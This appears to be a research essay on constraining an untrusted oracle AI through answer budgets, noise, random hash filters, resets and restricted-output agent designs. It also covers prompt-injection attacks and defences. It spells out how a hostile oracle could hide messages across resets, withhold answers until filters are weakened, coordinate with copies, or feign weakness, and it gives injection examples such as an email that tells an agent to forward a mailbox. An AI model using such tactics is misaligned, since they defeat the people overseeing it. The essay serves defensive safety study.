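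Another reader raised a problem that remains even if the oracle is episodic. Alice may have run many similar oracles before, and one that got out might free the others. If the current oracle decides to send its part of a dangerous message, it can infer that earlier oracles, reasoning the same way, probably sent theirs. Its decision therefore raises its estimate of the chance that a freed oracle will release it in the few moments before its episode ends. The decision doesn't cause the release, since the earlier oracles have already acted, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should act on this kind of evidence. With the payoffs above, the oracle would also have to think its release more than 80% likely, which seems a high estimate for so short a time. The worry is therefore rather speculative, but a different reward design would not obviously remove it.

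### What a reset erases

Sarma and Hay describe resetting the oracle after each question as a way to prevent long-term social engineering, in which it would manipulate its users over many answers. A reset deletes whatever the oracle has learned about the person asking. For this reason, the forum post *An AI-in-a-box success model* recommends starting new copies often, though it leaves open whether this makes generic persuasion much harder. It also suggests that a message that could persuade people in general would have to be longer than one tailored to a single reader. If so, resets and short answers work better together, because a reset forces the oracle to rely on generic persuasion and a short answer leaves less room for it.

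But successive copies are identical, so each can work out the same plan without remembering it. Suppose they want to pass a 100-bit message to an accomplice who sees both the questions and the answers. Each copy needs to know which bit to send, which it could work out from a date or serial number on the question. If Alice removes those, the copies and the accomplice can use a shared rule that turns the wording of a question into a number from 1 to 100, and each copy sends the bit in that position. On average, it takes about 520 questions for every position to come up at least once.

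Earlier answers also leave traces in the world. If Alice asks which of two alloys to test at high temperature, a fresh copy of the oracle may infer that a previous copy steered her away from ceramics, and it can continue steering her from there. She could avoid this by asking about something unrelated, but then she couldn't build on what she had learned.

*Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* (Häggström, 2018) analyses an oracle proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord. The oracle can only answer yes or no, and its users reset it after every answer. Häggström finds that it may in principle be able to smuggle out a dangerous message, but that it is unclear whether it could in practice. Much depends on how well it can hide that some of its answers are dishonest.

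Spot checks are a much better defence against long hidden messages than short ones. If a message has nothing to do with the questions, the oracle will have to give a false answer about half the time to send it. If Alice's staff check one answer in ten, a 20-bit message has about a 36% chance of getting through without a detected lie, and a 100-bit message about a 0.6% chance. The oracle could improve its chances by lying only where the truth is hard to establish, so Alice should also keep it from predicting which answers her staff will check.

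### A lifetime budget

Statisticians who publish figures from confidential records have a similar problem, because every figure reveals a little about the people in them. *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) showed how much a series of rough answers can reveal. For example, a hospital might have 1,000 patients, each of whom either has an infection or does not. Anyone may ask how many patients in a chosen group have it, and to protect its patients, the hospital gives counts that are off by up to 10.

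A snoop considers every possible list of infected patients and discards any that disagrees with one of the hospital's answers by more than 10. Every remaining list is wrong about at most 40 patients and right about at least 96%. If a remaining list wrongly shows g patients as healthy, the true count of infected patients in that group is g, while the list's count is 0. Both counts are within 10 of the hospital's answer for that group, so g is at most 20. By the same argument, the list wrongly shows at most 20 patients as infected.

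Asking about every possible group would take 2^1000 questions, but Dinur and Nissim also found a fast method that asks about random groups. For a large number of patients n, it needs roughly n × (log n)² questions, or tens of thousands for 1,000 patients. It works whenever the errors in the answers are much smaller than the square root of n. The hospital is honest and wants to keep its secret, whereas a hostile oracle wants to get something out. In both cases, limiting each answer does not limit what the whole series can convey.

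Differential privacy, which goes back to *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), limits how much many small answers can reveal in total. A program adds random noise to each figure, so that one person's record can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. For n figures the factor is at most e^(nε), so the privacy losses, measured by ε, add up. With ε at 0.1, one figure can shift a probability by up to about 11%, and 100 figures can shift it by a factor of up to about 22,000. The people in charge of the data set a limit on the total in advance, called the privacy budget, and stop publishing when they reach it.

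Alice can do the same with bits. If she allows 20 bits over the oracle's lifetime, she can ask 20 yes/no questions, or four questions with 32 possible answers each. The limit has to cover everyone whose answers could be combined. A thousand customers who each ask one yes/no question use 1,000 bits in total.

Budgets tend to grow once they limit what people want to do. In April 2021, the US Census Bureau released trial figures from the 2020 census with a total ε of 12.2. Users wanted more accuracy, and in June the bureau raised ε to a final value of 19.61. For an oracle, the same change in the worst-case factor would mean raising the limit from about 18 bits to about 28.

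### Adding noise to the answers

Noise could help Alice too. Suppose a trusted program unpredictably flips each yes/no answer with a probability of 45%, so that Alice receives the answer the oracle chose only 55% of the time. If she has no idea which of two options is better, a noisy answer raises her chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 55%, a tenth of the improvement she would get from an answer without noise, which would raise it to 100%. She has to ask ten times as many questions for the same benefit, but a hostile oracle now needs a lot of luck to produce one particular series of answers. In the table, a series of random answers always has a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster.

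| Benefit, counted in clean answers | Worst case with clean answers | Noisy answers needed | Worst case with noisy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About one in a million | 100 | About one in 4 million |
| 30 | No guarantee | 300 | About one in 100,000 |
| 100 | No guarantee | 1,000 | About 0.2% |

Privacy researchers rely on the same effect. When each loss is small, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers, as long as they accept a tiny chance that it will be larger. A series of 1,000 questions would probably have a higher random-answer risk than a series of 100, which reduces the advantage. Noise also suits only large numbers of small decisions, such as which of two samples to test first, because advice that is right 55% of the time is little help with a single important decision.

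An entry in *Contest* applied differential privacy to a counterfactual oracle, which predicts the message people would send back from the future. The entrant supposed that a hostile AI had written ten of every 100 possible messages. If people see only a noisy statistic, and each message can make any reading at most 1% more likely, the ten hostile messages together can make it at most about 10% more likely. Another participant objected that this would rule out most uses people want. The entrant's example was a count of how many messages sound panicked, which is safe but not very useful.

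### When one model learns from another's numbers

Answers can also influence a later oracle if developers use them as training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything besides numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. In another version, the first model had become malicious after training on insecure computer code. Copies trained on its numbers sometimes gave malicious answers as well, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

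In general, the effect appeared only when the two models shared a starting point. It did not pass from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5, which has a different origin. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If two models start with the same weights, a small enough step of training the second on any output of the first moves the second towards the first, or at least not away from it. The effect also disappeared when the researchers put the lists in the second model's prompt instead of training it on them. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found that the effect was fragile and that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

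These experiments used a lot of data. If each list held ten numbers of up to three digits, 10,000 lists could carry about a million bits, as much as 200,000 five-bit answers. The first model was also not trying to send anything. An oracle that chose its answers to influence its successor might need fewer, though no experiment has shown this. The obvious precaution is to leave an oracle's answers out of its successor's training data, since a reset achieves little if training restores what the reset erased.

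### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A lifetime budget | The oracle falls silent after a few dozen bits | Alice raises the limit when she needs another answer |
| Checking and rewarding each answer before the next question | One test per answer | Many questions have no parts that people can test |
| Unrelated questions | Alice can't build a large result out of small answers | Somebody who sees all the answers may combine them |
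| Noisy answers | Ten times as many questions, in the example above | The oracle may learn to predict the noise |
| Separately trained oracles | A full training run for each oracle | Different oracles may arrive at the same plan |

Separate training is the most expensive of these and the hardest to assess. The experiments with numbers are mildly encouraging because traits did not pass between models with different starting points, but those models were not trying to cooperate. One participant in *Contest* suggested comparing the answers of several oracles, on the theory that honest oracles would agree while dishonest ones would lie in different ways. A commenter replied that there may be only one most profitable lie, so dishonest oracles would agree too. Where people can check each answer, doing so is therefore easier to justify than paying for separate training.

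Armstrong's contest rules allowed one oracle per episode and required anyone who wanted to run more on the same problem to justify it. One entrant, sandfort, suggested occasionally hiding an oracle's pick and rewarding the oracle only if the pick matches a random option. In an extended version, sandfort proposed running many such oracles in sequence, with each adding a piece of advice on, for example, how to make a more effective processor. If the mechanism hides a piece, people stop there, try to build a processor with the advice they have, and base the reward on how well it performs. Otherwise they finish the series and use all the advice.

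This takes much less work than checking every step. If a series has 100 answers and the mechanism has a 0.1% chance of hiding each one, about 90% of series run to the end, and people build a test processor for only one series in ten. Each oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer and no later oracle runs, so it has no reason to begin a message for the others to finish. sandfort therefore expects the combined advice to be much safer than an equally long answer from one oracle.

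People must not ask again after an answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that the first oracle might otherwise anticipate the second one's answer, and would then no longer be predicting a world without oracles. A reader of *Oracle paper* suggested making the oracle assume that all its future answers will also go unread. Armstrong objected that the oracle would then be predicting a world in which answer after answer had vanished, where Alice would probably be behaving very oddly. He preferred to make the erasures rarer.

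The scheme depends entirely on the oracles' motives, because 100 answers from a list of 32 carry up to 500 bits, which is too many for the bound on a series of answers to guarantee anything. With these figures, at most about one answer in 32,000 earns a reward. And if a processor built from the first 40 pieces of advice doesn't work, the oracle that supplied the 41st earns nothing, however good its advice was.

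## Can a long answer leave the oracle only a few bits of free choice?

Suppose Alice asks an oracle to split a 600-digit number into its two prime factors and write the smaller one first. The answer takes about 2,000 bits, enough for a persuasive text. But only one answer is correct, and an ordinary program can check it by multiplying the factors. If the program deletes every wrong answer before anyone reads it, the oracle can only send the correct answer or nothing. That leaves it one bit of free choice, where free choice means the number of bits an oracle can still set as it likes once its answer has met every requirement.

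Most questions have more than one acceptable answer. One entrant in *Contest* wanted to publish an oracle's mathematical proofs for money, and assumed that a correct formal proof can't contain a hidden message. Armstrong replied that he could easily hide one by adding lemmas and steps that the proof doesn't need. Another participant suggested estimating how many decisions in a long proof are arbitrary, since each can carry information. If a proof has 10,000 steps and the oracle could write one step in ten in either of two ways, it has 1,000 bits of free choice, enough for about 170 words of English.

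Alice can therefore accept a long answer if she has some way to rule out nearly all the alternatives to it.

### A random filter

In *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024), Simon Fischer describes a method that rules out answers at random. Alice first writes a program that accepts any answer good enough for her purpose. S is the set of acceptable answers, D is the set of dangerous answers in S, and |S| and |D| are their sizes. Fischer assumes that |D| is far smaller than |S|, because an answer that does what Alice asked and also advances a hidden goal has to meet many more conditions.

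Alice then picks a random hash function, a rule that gives every possible answer a number from 0 to m − 1. She keeps only the answers numbered 0, which are on average one in m. (In the m-fold bound, m was the number of answers on a list, but here a larger m means fewer answers to choose from.) The oracle has to find an acceptable answer among those she keeps, and a program checks that the answer is acceptable and numbered 0 before anyone reads it.

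Parity checks make a simple hash function of the right kind. Suppose answers are strings of 0s and 1s. For each check, Alice tosses a coin for every position to decide whether to include it, then tosses once more to decide whether the included digits must add up to an odd or an even number. Half of all strings pass one such check, and one in 2^160 passes 160 checks. Alice should toss the coins only after she has fixed her test, so that nobody can adapt the test to the coins.

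### The two guarantees

Alice wants every dangerous answer to disappear and at least one acceptable answer to remain. Each dangerous answer survives with probability 1/m. The chance that at least one of them survives can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so:

chance that a dangerous answer survives ≤ |D| / m

For the other guarantee, consider how many acceptable answers survive. The average number is |S|/m. The hash function treats any two answers independently, so the variance of this number is the sum of the variances for single answers, which is less than |S|/m. Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance that a quantity lies at least a distance t from its average to the variance divided by t². If nothing survives, the number is 0, which is a distance of |S|/m from the average. Hence:

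chance that no acceptable answer survives < (|S|/m) / (|S|/m)² = m / |S|

Suppose there are 2^200 acceptable answers, Alice thinks 2^120 of them are dangerous, and she sets m at 2^160. Both chances are at most 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. About 2^40 acceptable answers survive, so the oracle's free choice falls from 200 bits to about 40, however long the answers are.

Now suppose Alice was wrong and 2^170 of the answers are dangerous. On average 1,024 of them survive. The second guarantee, applied to D instead of S, puts the chance that none survives below m/|D|, or one in 1,024. So a hostile oracle has a dangerous answer to send more than 99.9% of the time.

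| m | Chance that a dangerous answer survives, if \|D\| is 2^120 | The same, if \|D\| is 2^170 | Chance that no acceptable answer survives | Free choice left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^130 | At most 0.1% | Nearly 100% | Below 2^−70 | About 70 bits |
| 2^160 | At most 2^−40 | Over 99.9% | Below 2^−40 | About 40 bits |
| 2^190 | At most 2^−70 | At most one in a million | Below 0.1% | About 10 bits |

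Alice would have done better with the last row. A larger m brings a small chance of getting no answer, which is only a nuisance. She should therefore set m nearly as high as |S|, which requires a good estimate of |S| but only a rough one of |D|. Fischer suggests estimating |S| from similar, easier problems whose solutions people already know.

The first guarantee is the m-fold bound in another form. |D|/m equals |S|/m, the average number of survivors, times |D|/|S|, the share of acceptable answers that are dangerous. The survivors are in effect an answer list that chance has drawn from S, and the share is the random-answer risk. If Alice raises m all the way to |S|, about one answer survives on average and the oracle has almost nothing to choose. The result is close to a random draw from the acceptable answers, which is what a quantilizer produces. (If survival were fully independent from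 one answer to the next, nothing would survive 37% of the time.)

### Can the oracle find what survives?

An oracle that tried acceptable answers blindly would need about 2^160 attempts to find one that survives, which would take more than 10^22 years at a billion billion attempts per second. So the oracle has to exploit the structure of the hash function, much as people solve equations without trying every number. Fischer proposes telling the oracle the full rule and not just whether an answer passes. This makes the task easier, but nobody has shown that it makes it easy enough for questions people care about.

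He replies that the figures above assume an all-powerful oracle. A smaller m might be enough for a weaker oracle, because some dangerous answers could pass the filter but still be too hard for the oracle to find. This assumes that the filter doesn't make acceptable answers harder to find at a faster rate than dangerous ones. He says he has not explored this assumption in detail.

One commenter worried that extra constraints might force developers to train a stronger system, when they would rather train the weakest one that can do the job. Fischer liked the idea of using the weakest system but doubted that anyone could measure a system's strength or a task's difficulty. If developers raise the strength step by step until the system succeeds at the task, a deceptive system can pretend to be weaker than it is. He calls his method a "measure of last resort" and would much prefer that nobody build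 such an oracle.

Alice also has to protect the checking program. A string that exploits a bug in the program doesn't have to be an acceptable answer, so it can be outside D, where the first guarantee doesn't apply. If an attack needs only 200 particular bits in a 10,000-bit string, there are 2^9,800 such strings, and a great many will pass any filter Alice can use. She therefore needs a small, carefully written checker on a computer that she can wipe afterwards. The checker must also recognize a good answer, so the method only helps where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Fischer would allow a slow checker, even a large language model, but a language model gives an attacker more to exploit than a proof checker does.

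### How rare are dangerous answers?

Fischer expects |D| to be small because plans to take over the world are hard to devise. That reasoning is plausible for some dangers. For example, a particular 100-bit message in a given code would appear by chance in one of 2^100 proofs, so even a filter that left 40 bits of free choice would let it through at most once in 2^60 attempts.

A commenter asked about backdoors in software that an AI had written. The worst ones might need a particular way of writing the code, a subtle compiler bug and a hardware timing fault, all at once, and no test would find them. Fischer thought his method would work well against these backdoors, since they should be very rare among all the valid ways to write a program.

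But a danger can also be common among acceptable plans, as in Gwern's example of the default database password. A random filter doesn't remove a mistake that half of those plans contain. Another commenter pointed out that the people receiving a design may lack the knowledge to use it safely, as James Watt would if somebody gave him a nuclear power plant without telling him about radioactivity. If the test doesn't cover radiation, an honest oracle's design could be as deadly as a hostile one's.

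Such dangers become more common as the task gets more ambitious. One reader thought the method very useful for modest goals but doubted that |D| would be small for any plan that could change the course of history, because most of those plans deploy technology that could also take over the world. Fischer largely accepts this, as he did in his debate with Gwern. His example is asking the AI that runs a paperclip factory for 10^30 paperclips, which would go badly even if the AI had no hidden goal.

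He also suggests that users could estimate |D| by asking for answers they believe are dangerous, lowering m until the oracle finds one, and discarding the results. The estimate can't be trusted in the most important case, where the oracle holds these answers back, because D would then look smaller than it is.

### An oracle that waits for a weaker filter

If the oracle sends nothing, Alice will be tempted to lower m and try again, so a hostile oracle only has to stay silent until m is low enough for a dangerous answer to survive. In the example with 2^120 dangerous answers, the first guarantee is worthless once m falls to 2^120. At 2^110, about 1,000 dangerous answers survive on average.

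Fischer's remedy is to use several different oracles, or to retrain an oracle after it fails, and compare the results. He admits that this fails if all sufficiently capable oracles arrive at the same rule for when to stay silent. One commenter wanted to start with a huge m and lower it slowly to get a proof with only a couple of bits of free choice, and would give up on any oracle that withheld answers. But Alice can't easily tell whether an oracle is withholding an answer or has failed to find one. With m at 2^160, the hash function causes less than one silence in a trillion, but the oracle may be unable to search well enough, or Alice may have overestimated |S|.

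A fixed minimum for m would help more. Suppose Alice decides beforehand to halve m after every silence, with a fresh hash function each time, and to stop for good at 2^140. The chances that a dangerous answer survives add up to less than two in a million over all 21 attempts. The minimum is only as good as her estimate of |D|, but the oracle can't get her to lower it by staying silent.

### The shortest proof, or the first in the alphabet

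In the discussion of mathematical proofs in *Contest*, a participant called Gurkenglas suggested removing the free choice by accepting only the shortest proof of a theorem. Another participant proposed ordering all proofs like words in a dictionary and accepting only the first. If the rules are combined, so that the oracle must give the first of the shortest proofs, only one answer is permitted and the oracle can only choose whether to send it.

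Somebody then has to establish that no shorter proof exists. Gurkenglas would make the oracle prove this to a simple checking program and never show people that second proof. But the second proof may be far harder to find than the first. Anyone who has a proof can in principle test every shorter string, but for an interesting proof there are far too many to test. Without this guarantee, Alice gets the shortest proof the oracle chooses to report, which could be the shortest one that contains a hidden message.

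Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, had tried to get the same result through incentives. A program asks an oracle for a proof of length 1 and tells people only whether it received a valid one. It then asks a new oracle for a proof of length 2, and so on until one succeeds. Next, it settles the proof's digits one at a time, trying 0 first. An oracle can withhold a proof but can't fake one, because the program checks the proof. Christiano assumed that each oracle would care above all about avoiding the penalty for failure. Under that assumption, people would get the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs that the oracles could find.

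This takes about two questions per bit, but he also described a faster version that needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long. About 40 questions find the right length by repeatedly halving the range. Another 40 find how many random constraints, each satisfied by half of all possible proofs, will leave only one proof. The program passes on a whole proof only after these questions. This method predates Fischer's filter by 14 years and is essentially the same, with m adjusted until one answer remains.

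Yudkowsky objected that the oracles might cooperate without communicating, by predicting one another. For instance, they could all refuse to give any proof except the alphabetically first one that contains some harmful message, so the oracles that received earlier questions would deliberately fail. Christiano first replied that no oracle would accept the worst possible outcome for itself to help the others. He later withdrew the scheme, noting that it "doesn't work at all". Another participant had suggested that each oracle might commit to cooperating before it knew whether it would be among the winners or the losers. Yudkowsky's objection applies to any procedure that changes its next question after a failure, including one that lowers Fischer's m.

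Preferring the shortest answer can do harm when the answer is a plan, even if every oracle is honest, because the shortest plan leaves out every precaution that the test doesn't require. A random acceptable plan would include some of those precautions by chance. So the rule suits mathematical proofs, because a proof that passes the checker is valid however short it is.

Gurkenglas later proposed a more general version, in which the oracle submits a program that draws answers at random. The oracle must also prove that the program makes no answer more than c times as likely as a uniform random draw from the acceptable answers would. If there are 1,000 acceptable answers and c is 4, no answer can have a probability above 0.4%. With c at 1, the oracle decides only whether Alice gets an answer at all, and each doubling of c gives it one more bit. The oracle no longer has to search for a survivor,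 but it has to prove a fact about the whole set of acceptable answers, which may be as hard as proving that a proof is the shortest.

### Noise that limits what hostile content can do

Adding noise can limit an oracle's free choice when no program can tell good content from bad. In the *Contest* entry that applied differential privacy, people see only a noisy statistic about 100 messages from the future, ten of them written by a hostile AI. If changing all ten hostile messages can at most double the probability of any value people might see, the hostile AI has at most one bit of influence, however long its messages are.

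Suppose the statistic is the number of messages that sound panicked. One message can change the count by at most 1. If ten messages together may make a reading at most twice as likely, each may make it at most about 7% more likely, because 1.07 multiplied by itself ten times is about 2. Noise that meets this limit has a standard deviation of about 20. Alice could then tell 10 panicked messages from 90, but not 40 from 50. At the stricter limit of 1% per message, which the entrant also used, the standard deviation is about 140, so the noise hides a count between 0 and 100.

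Collecting more messages does not help if the hostile share stays the same. With 1,000 hostile messages among 10,000, the noise has to be 100 times as large and again comes to about 20% of the scale. The reading becomes more precise only if Alice assumes a smaller hostile share. If she assumes that one message in 100 is hostile, the standard deviation falls to 2. But she has no better way of knowing this share than Fischer's users have of knowing |D|.

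The entrant described how to add noise to richer answers. A program starts from the true answer and makes every other answer 1% less likely for each step between it and the true one. If the answer is the full list of 100 messages and each step replaces one message, a list with every message replaced is still 37% as likely as the true list. There are so many such lists that the program will almost certainly print one, and Alice will read gibberish. The noise would also ruin a proof, because random changes would make it invalid.

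Something between a count and a full text might work. The entrant suggested using the messages to forecast share prices and looking for a trading strategy that makes money even if some of the forecasts are fake. But traders who assumed that the smallest fraction of messages was hostile would add the least noise and trade on the most precise forecasts, so, as the entrant noted, the market would reward the least cautious traders.

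## Where are restricted answers used today, and would developers keep to them?

Developers already restrict language models to short lists of answers, usually because they worry about what the model reads and seldom because they fear the model itself. An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as an email account, and it cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions in the text it is working on. If Alice asks an agent to summarize her messages and one of them contains an instruction to forward her mailbox to a stranger, the agent may forward it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

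Developers can train models to ignore instructions planted in untrusted text, or use filters to detect them, but attackers keep finding wordings that get through. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on current language models. They recommend restricting the agent so that untrusted text cannot trigger a consequential action.

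### Separating the reader from the tools

One simple design is the action selector, in which the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions. A shop's chatbot might be allowed to send a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the password or payment settings. The model matches the customer's request to one of these three actions, and an ordinary program carries it out. The result never goes back to the model, so nothing hidden in the shop's data can influence it. However, somebody has to foresee every request, and for an assistant that searches and sorts files, this loses most of the benefit of using a language model.

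The dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, is less restrictive. One model plans and uses the tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a second model that has no tools. An ordinary program stores the second model's output under a label, and the first model can give an instruction such as "email the contents of this label to Alice" without seeing the output. This works for summaries, but not when the first model's next step depends on the text's content.

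In that case the reader has to send the planner some information, and a short answer is the safest way to do it. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among Alice's files and email them to the accountants. It starts a separate reader for each file, and each reader can answer only yes or no. At worst, a file with hidden instructions gets itself sent to the accountants, which its author could also have done with a real invoice.

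*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a general rule. Its system, FIDES, labels each piece of data with how far to trust its source and what type of answer it contains. A policy can then block an action that depends on a stranger's free text but allow one that depends on a yes or no, because the stranger's influence is limited to one bit. For example, the planner might be told only whether an email requests a meeting. A second reader then extracts the details, and the program copies them into the calendar without showing them to the planner. *SPA* (2026) describes a similar agent, whose planner writes the question and the format of the reply. The reader has to fill in that format and add nothing, and it can report failure if the format includes a value for failure.

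### What the restriction costs

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such limits by building three agents, each with and without the restriction. In the restricted versions, the reader models may return only numbers, a yes or no, or items from a list the developer has vetted.

| Agent | What the reader returns | Successful attacks, without and with the restriction | Tasks completed when nobody attacks, without and with it |
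|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 31.7%, then 0% | 21.8%, then 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings | A list of time slots | 63.0%, then 0% | 90.0%, then 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | A type of bug, a rough size for the repair, and places in the code | 98.9%, then 0% | 68.3%, then 45.0% |

In the shopping tests, the attacker's review claimed that the product was an illegal substance and told the agent to leave the page. In the scheduling tests, the attacker asked for the user's private appointments. Both restricted agents resisted the attacks and did their ordinary work as well as before. The bug-fixing agent succeeded a third less often, because a list of line numbers can't convey the written explanations in bug reports. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable testing to find a good answer format for this agent.

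The 0% figure applies only to injected commands. A dishonest review can still give a product a bad score, and a misleading bug report can still send the agent to the wrong file. One false review makes little difference, though, because the shopping agent uses the median score. An attacker who controls the reader is like a hostile oracle, and what he can achieve depends on what the planner does with each permitted answer.

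These answers are also not always small. If a program has 2,000 files of 1,000 lines each and the reader names five places in the code, the reply can carry about 170 bits by my count, roughly as much as a long English sentence. The defence works because the planner treats the numbers as line numbers and doesn't look for a coded message in them. Relying on that is reasonable when the attacker is a stranger who wrote a bug report, but it would be unwise with a superintelligent reader, especially if the planner were a copy of the same model and could work out the code.

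One part of the bug-fixing agent is closer to Armstrong's answer list. A model without access to the bug report writes three repair plans, and a judge with access to it returns only the number of the best plan. The judge therefore contributes at most 1.6 bits, and the attacker does not help write the options.

The wording of an option can sway a model's choice, so it matters who writes the options. *OI-Bench* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with an extra option containing text meant to sway the model. On one set of questions, an option worded as a threat reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 77% to 58%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed at 78%. An agent that picks from a list of search results or product names could be swayed in the same way if strangers can write the entries.

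Other dual-model designs sacrifice more usefulness. CaMeL, for example, has the planner write a complete program before any model reads untrusted text. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that on newly generated tests with GPT-4o mini, CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 45% to 5%, but also reduced completed tasks from 70% to 32.5%. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected text, allowed 12.5% of attacks and completed 75% of tasks. Many businesses would prefer PromptArmor's result, although filters of this kind offer no guarantee against an attacker who adapts to them.

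FIDES stopped every attack that violated its policies. With GPT-4o, it completed about 50% of tasks on average across four kinds of work, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. But these figures don't show how one-bit answers affect task completion, because Costa and colleagues left constrained outputs out of the version they tested. Most of the tasks didn't need them. The planner's next step depended on the content of the data in 5% of the office tasks but over 40% of the banking and messaging tasks.

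### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that answers with probabilities, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version. A user supplies a statement that is either true or false, and the system's Predictor returns the probability that it is true. A surrounding program can also use the Predictor to estimate how much more likely harm would be if people received the answer than if they received none. If the difference is too large, the program withholds the probability and returns "no prediction".

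Armstrong assumes that the oracle already has the goal of escaping and tries to leave it no useful way to do so. Bengio and colleagues want to train a system that never acquires that goal. They would rewrite most of its training data as reports of what somebody said, so that the system treats human goals as facts to explain rather than examples to imitate. They would also never reward a prediction for what happened after people read it. Christiano describes similar training, in which a forecaster gets no credit for making events more predictable. If several announcements would each come true if made, as in the bank run example, the surrounding program chooses among them by rules that people can inspect.

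Their main safety result has the same form as the m-fold bound:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If Predictors were drawn at random before any training and grouped by their score on the training objective, R would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Alice can count the answers on a list, but nobody has measured R or C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a dangerous Predictor has to make many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards dangerous behaviour for being dangerous.

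The argument therefore doesn't cover harm from a single wrong answer, such as a false missile warning. Nor does it cover prompt injection or people who misuse an honest Predictor. A limit on bits has some of the same gaps, but it doesn't depend on how training went, so the two approaches could complement each other.

Scientist AI doesn't strictly keep to short answers, because it can return a probability along with the statements it reasoned from, in ordinary language. These statements help people check the answer, but a hostile system could also use them to try to persuade people. Users who want the protection of an answer limited to a few bits would have to do without the statements or have a separate program check them.

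The design is also far from finished. The step that rewrites the training data exists only as a list of requirements, so no one knows how much usefulness would be lost. The design also needs a model whose probabilities don't depend on how a question is divided up, and researchers can already test today's models for this. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a supplier is reliable, an 80% chance that a project finishes on time if the supplier is reliable, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Asked directly how likely the project is to finish on time, the model should answer 50%. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests leading models for this kind of consistency, and notes that earlier work found language models breaking even simpler rules of probability.

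Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the Predictor to supervise an agent. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the likely consequences. The agent can write text of any length, but the Predictor's number serves only to allow or block the action.

### Inspectors that report only a verdict

Restricted answers can also protect the data a model reads. Suppose two countries agree not to use AI for certain purposes, and each wants to check on the other without revealing its own secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that one country write a classifier and the other run it on the questions and answers passing through its AI systems. The classifier may send back only "permitted" or "not permitted".

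This is Lampson's confinement problem again, since one party runs another's program on private data. Each verdict carries only one bit, but the classifier might judge a million responses a day at a large data centre. If the classifier's authors can see which responses it flagged, ten flags among a million can carry about 178 bits, and fifteen are enough for a 256-bit cryptographic key. The country running the classifier could protect itself by sending only one verdict per day. The proposal also allows further inspection of flagged responses, for example by a multinational committee working offline. This would probably reveal that the fifteen flags were unjustified.

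Another scheme allows much longer messages but leaves almost no choice about their content, as when an oracle is asked for the prime factors of a number. In *If you can't trust then verify*, the inspecting side has a computer that sees every file leaving a data centre. In normal operation, the computer may send out only a hash of each file, a number computed from the contents by a fixed rule. A hash is often 256 bits long, but each file has only one correct hash, and the scheme cross-checks them all.

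Inspectors could use language models to check things that a fixed rule can't, such as whether a research plan is dangerous. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes using a model as a neutral third party that reads both sides' data and can't pass it on. In *Auditor in a box*, the model runs in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that hides its contents from the machine's owner and can prove which program it is running. Two parties who distrust each other approve the audit plan in advance, and each learns only the agreed results. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes how an inventor could show an idea to a buyer's AI agent in an enclave, which would delete everything the agent learned if there were no deal.

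Restricting the verdict protects secrets, but the verdict can still be wrong. The model in *Auditor in a box* is public, so each party can experiment on an identical copy until it finds a document that gets a favourable verdict. As before, the danger comes from a person who supplies misleading text, and it exists even if the model is neither superintelligent nor hostile.

### Would competition remove the limits?

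One objection is that developers compete on usefulness, and limiting the harm an AI can do also makes it less useful. A company that sells only "yes", "no" and "maybe" loses customers to one whose model writes text, which in turn loses them to one whose model can hold a conversation or use tools. Each developer expects its rivals to loosen their restrictions, so it has little reason to wait. Even a developer without rivals would be tempted to loosen them. If Alice asks a yes/no oracle about a design for a better battery, it can't tell her that she forgot to mention the price of the materials. After a few unhelpful answers, she will want to let it say more. Gwern has argued that the incentives generally favour AI systems with more freedom to act.

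The spread of agents supports this, because developers have given their models tools despite a known and serious weakness. Jacob and colleagues point to products such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI, which can work through large collections of code on their own. They also note that OWASP, an organization that publishes guidance on software security, ranks prompt injection as the top vulnerability of systems built on language models.

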